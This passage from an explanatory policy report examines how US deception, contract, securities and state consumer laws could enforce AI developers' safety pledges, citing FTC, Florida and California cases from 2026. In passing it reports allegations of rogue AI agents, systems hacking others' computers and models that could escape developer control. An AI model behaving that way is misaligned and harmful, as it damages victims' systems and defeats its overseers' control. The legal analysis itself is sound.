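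Critics fear that the White House will politicise technical judgments on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that the centre will alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. The administration's ties to the companies make these fears more reasonable. AI executives and investors were among the largest donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, and his wife together gave it $25 million.

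Others think a closer connection to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is also plausible. The June order did not mention the centre and gave the hacking threshold to the NSA. A team of a few dozen people inside a standards agency can easily lose an argument with an intelligence service, and access to the White House might help it be heard. More money is less certain, because Congress decides the budget and the president can only request funds.

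The centre never had formal independence from politics. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, and in 2025 that secretary rewrote the centre's tasks in a press statement. Britain's institute also moved closer to the head of government when it joined the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but the British government announced that move, and the institute has since published alarming results about two OpenAI models. The American arrangement is informal, so no document sets out what the White House may ask for or whether it can see a report before the centre finishes it. If an official asked the centre to soften a finding, the request might leave no record.

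The evidence so far supports the worry about interference more than the hope of influence, though nobody has shown that the White House changed any result. The centre had stopped publishing by August, apparently before the new arrangement, so the White House link cannot be the whole cause. By early November, the closer connection had brought neither a permanent director nor a reported increase in funds. The strongest evidence against interference would be a published evaluation that embarrasses one of the companies whose leaders stood behind Trump on 29 September.

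## How existing law can reach a broken promise

Neither the Accord nor the pledges of 2023 and 2024 gave anyone a right to sue over a breach. But AI developers must also obey older American laws on deception, contracts and the sale of shares, most of which penalise false statements rather than broken promises. A company that promises an outside audit and skips it has made a false statement only if it never meant to hold the audit, or if it goes on telling people that it holds such audits.

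### Deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show to prove deception:

- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers
- consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances
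- materiality, meaning that the claim is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it presumes that express claims are material. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, so a customer who feels cheated can complain to the agency but cannot sue under that section.

Materiality is likely to be the hardest element to establish for AI safety promises. Someone who wants a recipe doesn't choose a chatbot for its biosecurity tests, though a bank that plans to run AI agents inside its own network may well care whether outsiders have checked the developer's controls. A company could also argue that a promise to the president at the White House is a political statement, not an advertisement. That argument gets weaker once the company repeats the promise to customers, as OpenAI did when it put the 2023 commitments on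 its website.

### The precedent of false privacy promises

The closest precedent comes from data protection. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker privacy rules, so in 2000 the United States and the European Union set up a programme called Safe Harbor. An American company joined by declaring to the Commerce Department each year that it followed a set of privacy principles. Joining was voluntary, but if a company falsely claimed to comply, the FTC could act against it for deception under section 5. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 and worked in much the same way until the EU's highest court struck it down in 2020.

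The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor case in 2009, nine years after the programme began. It eventually brought roughly forty cases, most of them against companies that claimed a membership they had let lapse. In January 2014 it settled with twelve companies at once, including three American football teams. Its first Privacy Shield cases, in 2017, were against three companies that claimed to belong but had never finished applying.

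Officials could prove these cases by comparing a company's website with the Commerce Department's list. Cases about whether a member followed the principles were rarer, and the best known, against Google and Facebook in 2011, were part of wider privacy complaints. If the FTC treated AI promises the same way, it would mostly pursue claims that are easy to check, such as a company's claim to have hired an auditor, and would seldom examine how good the safeguards were.

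The FTC's case against TRUSTe is especially close to a missing audit. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every holder once a year. The FTC alleged that the company had skipped the check more than 1,000 times, and in 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

Most companies pay the FTC nothing for a first deception. Google and Facebook, for example, paid it no fines in 2011. The agency can normally seek a civil penalty only if a company violates an earlier order, breaks a specific rule, or does something the company knows the FTC has already condemned in another case. For many years the FTC also asked federal courts to make companies give money back, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency relied on did not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower procedure if the conduct was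 plainly dishonest.

A first breach usually leads to an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat it. Breaking the order is much more expensive, with a maximum penalty of over $50,000 per violation. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for violating its 2011 order, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019.

An order can also require outside checks. Google and Facebook had to let independent assessors review their privacy programmes every two years, and the FTC could make an AI company undergo the audits it had falsely advertised. But the accounting firm PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls for the two years to February 2017, even though Facebook learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users.

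### Contract and promissory estoppel

A promise counts as a contract only if the parties meant to be legally bound and each gave something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. The usual remedy for breaking a contract is damages.

The Accord probably fails on both counts. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that nobody meant it to be legally binding, and none of its reported terms commits the government to anything in return. The companies may have hoped for lighter regulation, but that hope does not count as consideration. The testing agreements are probably non-binding too, although they are a little closer to a bargain because the companies get expert findings in exchange for access.

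Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable without consideration. The plaintiff must show that the company should have expected people to act on its promise, that the plaintiff did act on it, and that enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice. Courts often award only what the plaintiff lost by relying on the promise.

Two cases show that a claim over a broken promise can depend heavily on whom the company was addressing. Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted. An employee told her the company would take care of it, but it did nothing for about two months. In 2009 a federal appeals court let her claim based on that promise go ahead. By contrast, passengers sued Northwest Airlines for giving their data to NASA despite a privacy statement on its website, and in 2004 a judge held that the statement was a general policy and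 not a contract. The judge also noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it.

A safety pledge to the whole country looks much more like the airline's privacy statement. A member of the public would struggle to show that they did anything differently because six executives signed the Accord. A government might say it delayed a law because of a pledge, but a court is unlikely to treat that kind of political decision as reliance.

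Businesses that buy access to a model can protect themselves by writing the promised audit into the contract. Governments, which are large customers, can do the same. A purchasing agency could require an outside audit before each major release and refuse to pay without one. This would make the pledge a contractual duty without any new law, though only the agency could enforce it.

### Statements to investors

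Larger sums are available under securities law. Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Nvidia are publicly traded, and private AI developers are now filing to go public. The documents a company files before selling shares describe its business and risks, so they are likely to cover safety.

Investors who sue a company for fraud have to prove that it made a false or misleading statement about something material, that it knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. They usually point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out. If a material misstatement is in the documents for a public offering, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Congress protects some honest forecasts by companies that are already listed, but not forecasts made in initial public offerings.

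The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these laws, can fine a company for a first offence. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for making false claims about their use of AI.

The main obstacle is that courts dismiss claims over vague optimism because they assume no sensible investor relies on it. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had violated. The judges thought that such a code expresses a company's hopes and does not guarantee that everyone will follow it. Courts would almost certainly treat "We take safety seriously" the same way.

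Investors have had more success challenging specific statements. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, investors sued BP, alleging that it had presented a new safety management system as covering its operations when the system did not apply to contractor-owned rigs, including Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge allowed parts of the case to proceed. An AI company could make a similar mistake by telling investors that it monitors its models during training without monitoring the internal research models most likely to cause trouble.

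### State consumer law

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many go further than the federal one. Florida's law defines deception in nearly the same terms as the FTC does. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI explains that the state can also sue over unfair practices, such as those that cause consumers substantial injury, and over unconscionable ones.

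Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Unlike the FTC, the state can seek this penalty for a first violation. A hundred violations would equal the $1 million maximum that California's SB 53 sets for breaking a safety framework, and Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. A court would still have to decide whether to count one violation per advertisement or one per person who saw it.

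California's Unfair Competition Law also lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property because of the practice. They can win a court order and get back what they paid, but they cannot get damages. The law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a plaintiff can often sue over a violation of another statute, even one that gives private people no right to sue. Someone may try this with SB 53, although a company would reply that legislators left enforcement to the Attorney General.

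California also has the most useful precedent on promises made to the public rather than to buyers. Nike had answered critics of working conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters. In 2002 the state's highest court held that such statements could count as commercial speech and so be subject to false advertising laws. Nike settled for $1.5 million the next year. A company that answers critics of its AI models by describing its safety tests could face the same argument. However, the man who sued Nike had not lost anything himself, and in 2004 voters changed the law to prevent suits like his.

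### What the federal investigation covers

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major American regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI agents. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, before the Accord was signed on 29 September, so it cannot have begun as an inquiry into whether anyone broke the Accord.

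On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that the agency uses to collect evidence before deciding whether to sue. A person familiar with the investigation told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later.

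The request for marketing materials is the best sign that the FTC is considering a deception case. Lawyers can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with its internal records. If the two conflict, the FTC could argue that the company made a false claim. If they don't, the FTC could still argue that the companies acted unfairly by running dangerous tests with weak controls. It would then have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits. Neither theory requires the FTC to show that a company broke a promise to the government. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

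The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to Axios. He helps manage the administration's dealings with the industry while his agency investigates two of its leading companies. The Force has been fairly stern. In October it responded to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems by announcing that all AI companies must report and fix incidents immediately. But a company could reasonably wonder whether the FTC's decision to sue will depend only on the evidence.

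### Florida and the eight states

Florida's lawsuit of 1 June 2026 comes closest to testing a broken safety promise in court. The state is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over harm to users, including suicides, violence and the collection of children's data. It cites broken promises as evidence that OpenAI did not mean what it told the public.

One is OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. Florida alleges, relying on a *New Yorker* article, that the team got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest machines, which would be at most a tenth of the promised share. OpenAI could point to the wording of its July 2023 announcement, which offered 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Those four years had not ended when the company dissolved the team in 2024. But OpenAI would still need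 to show that it gave the promised computing power to the same work elsewhere.

Florida also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of safety tests into one week, although its own Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation. The state's deception claim includes the allegation that OpenAI was "falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing". This is the closest the state comes to suing OpenAI simply for breaking the framework. To win on this point, Florida would have to show what reasonable consumers understood by such statements and that the testing fell short of that understanding. A framework helps the state's case because it is the company's own description of adequate testing.

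Florida also claims negligence, arguing that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty to make ChatGPT safe when it chose to sell it in the state. American courts sometimes hold people responsible for protective work they volunteered to do and then did carelessly. The rule normally requires physical harm, and often also requires that someone relied on the work or that the carelessness increased the danger. It could help someone injured by an untested model, but not someone whose only complaint is that a company skipped an audit.

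On 28 September Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors off ChatGPT, and end misrepresentations of its safety, reliability and accuracy. The motion cites the breach of Hugging Face, an attack on the programming service RubyGems and attempts to hack American government websites. Florida's lawyers also cited the company's public support for restraint, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

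Only the request about misrepresentation follows directly from deception law. A court can order a company to stop making a false claim about a product, but it would need a broader theory, such as public nuisance, to control which models the company may develop. The motion was still pending on 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI told Reuters it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would resume only with additional safeguards. The suit, the hacking incidents and the FTC may each have contributed to that decision.

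Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections such as parental controls and would keep working with experts and the states.

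These cases are again about what the company told consumers, not what it promised governments. They will probably worry OpenAI more than SB 53 does because more money is at stake. States won $942 million from Meta with the same approach, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

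### The California suit

On 12 November four non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, from developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law and name five practices that they consider unlawful, Bot Mutiny reports:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
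- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

This suit rests on nuisance law, not on a broken promise. The groups argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Those are standard elements of a nuisance, which California law already prohibits, so the groups do not need a statute that bans superintelligence.

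They also have to show that they lost money or property themselves. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. That claim has a good basis in a 2023 decision in which California's highest court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after the association spent staff time responding to the insurer's practices.

The request to halt all new models is much more ambitious. Judges may well think legislators should make a decision of this size, and most of the harm the groups fear has not happened yet. Their strongest claim is against deploying systems that hack others, because this has produced identifiable victims. A court that accepted only that claim could order better controls without halting development. No court had ruled on any of the claims by 13 November.

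### One missing audit, two versions

Suppose a publicly traded company that signed the Accord releases a new model without an outside audit. In one version, it says nothing about an audit. In the other, it tells investors, and 2,000 business customers in Florida by email, that an independent auditor has approved its controls.

| Route | The company makes no claim | The company claims that the audit took place |
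|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Weak, unless its website presents outside audits as its normal practice | Strong, but probably an order and no fine |
| Contract | Nothing for the government or the public | Good for a customer whose contract mentions the audit |
| Promissory estoppel | Weak, because few people could show that they acted on the Accord | Little needed, since a customer misled into buying can claim misrepresentation instead |
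| Securities law | Weak, because a goal without a date resembles vague optimism | Strong if the share price falls when the truth comes out |
| Florida consumer law | Weak, for the same reasons as under the FTC Act | Strong, with penalties from the first violation |

If the company makes no claim, it can even deny that it broke a promise. The Accord's reported terms do not require an audit before each release, so the company can say the audit is still coming. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with an internal email showing that executives decided before the signing never to hire an auditor, because the promise would then have been false when it was made. An FTC demand or a whistleblower might produce such an email, but outsiders would struggle to find it on their own.

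The false claim concerns a past event that either happened or didn't, so a court need not decide what counts as adequate safety. If a Florida court counted each of the 2,000 emails as a wilful violation, the maximum penalty would be $20 million, at $10,000 each. The claim could also violate SB 53, under which the maximum penalty would be lower. A rival that had paid for a real audit could sue under the federal law against false advertising if it lost sales.

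A customer's losses might be small. If it paid $100,000 for a year's access, and similar access to an audited model was worth $105,000, it lost about $5,000, far less than a lawsuit would cost. All 2,000 customers together would have lost $10 million, but many companies' terms of service require private arbitration and rule out joint lawsuits. A public prosecutor or a large investor is therefore more likely to sue than the customers are.

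The model is equally dangerous in both versions. A company that openly announced, "We released this without an audit because our competitors were ahead," would face less legal risk than the one that lied, even if its model was worse. Deception and securities laws mostly enforce honesty about safety rather than safety itself. They help with safety when customers, investors or legislators react to the truth.

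### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Deception law gives companies the same reason to promise less as SB 53 does, and it doesn't require them to publish a framework, as SB 53 does. Under deception law, a company can generally stay quiet about its audits as long as its silence doesn't mislead anyone.

Privacy programmes offer some evidence that companies will stay in a voluntary scheme when the FTC enforces its promises. Safe Harbor had more than 4,000 members by 2015, and Privacy Shield had more than 5,300 in 2020. But those members gained an accepted legal basis for moving European data to the United States, while the Accord's signatories got goodwill and a ceremony. Companies would probably be more willing to stay in an enforced pledge if keeping it brought a comparable benefit, such as eligibility for government contracts.

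Companies kept publishing privacy policies, partly because California has required most commercial websites to have one since 2004. But many policies became long documents with phrases such as "reasonable security measures" that a regulator would find hard to prove false. Safety frameworks already contain similar wording.

Defenders of enforcement can also reply that the public loses little when a company withdraws a promise it did not intend to keep, because customers and governments then know not to rely on it. If one developer will state in writing that an auditor approved its controls and another won't, insurers and large buyers can ask why. This works only if someone asks, and ordinary users of a free chatbot rarely will.

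The objection is more persuasive when applied to warnings. In the California suit, the groups quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Florida uses Altman's remarks similarly. Courts have good reason to consider what executives knew, but lawyers who see these complaints will be tempted to tell their clients to stop discussing catastrophe in public, which would deprive governments and voters of useful information. A judge could limit this effect by distinguishing a general forecast about the technology from a company's knowledge of a specific fault in its product.

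Joint promises carry an additional risk, because companies can be sued for keeping them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a suit that four paying subscribers filed on 18 September on behalf of a proposed national class. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is a 12 September essay in which Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and the public replies from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who agreed with him the same day.

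The companies may defeat the suit because public agreement with an essay is not necessarily a deal. The subscribers do not object to a company that slows down on its own. But under several safety frameworks, a company will now hold back only if its competitors do, so it needs some way to coordinate with them. The Accord's signatories also plan to meet regularly to update their standards. Antitrust law usually permits companies to agree on genuine safety standards, but it is much stricter about agreements to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and suggested that the government mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. Congress could go further and exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law if the companies publish the terms and accept penalties for breaking them.
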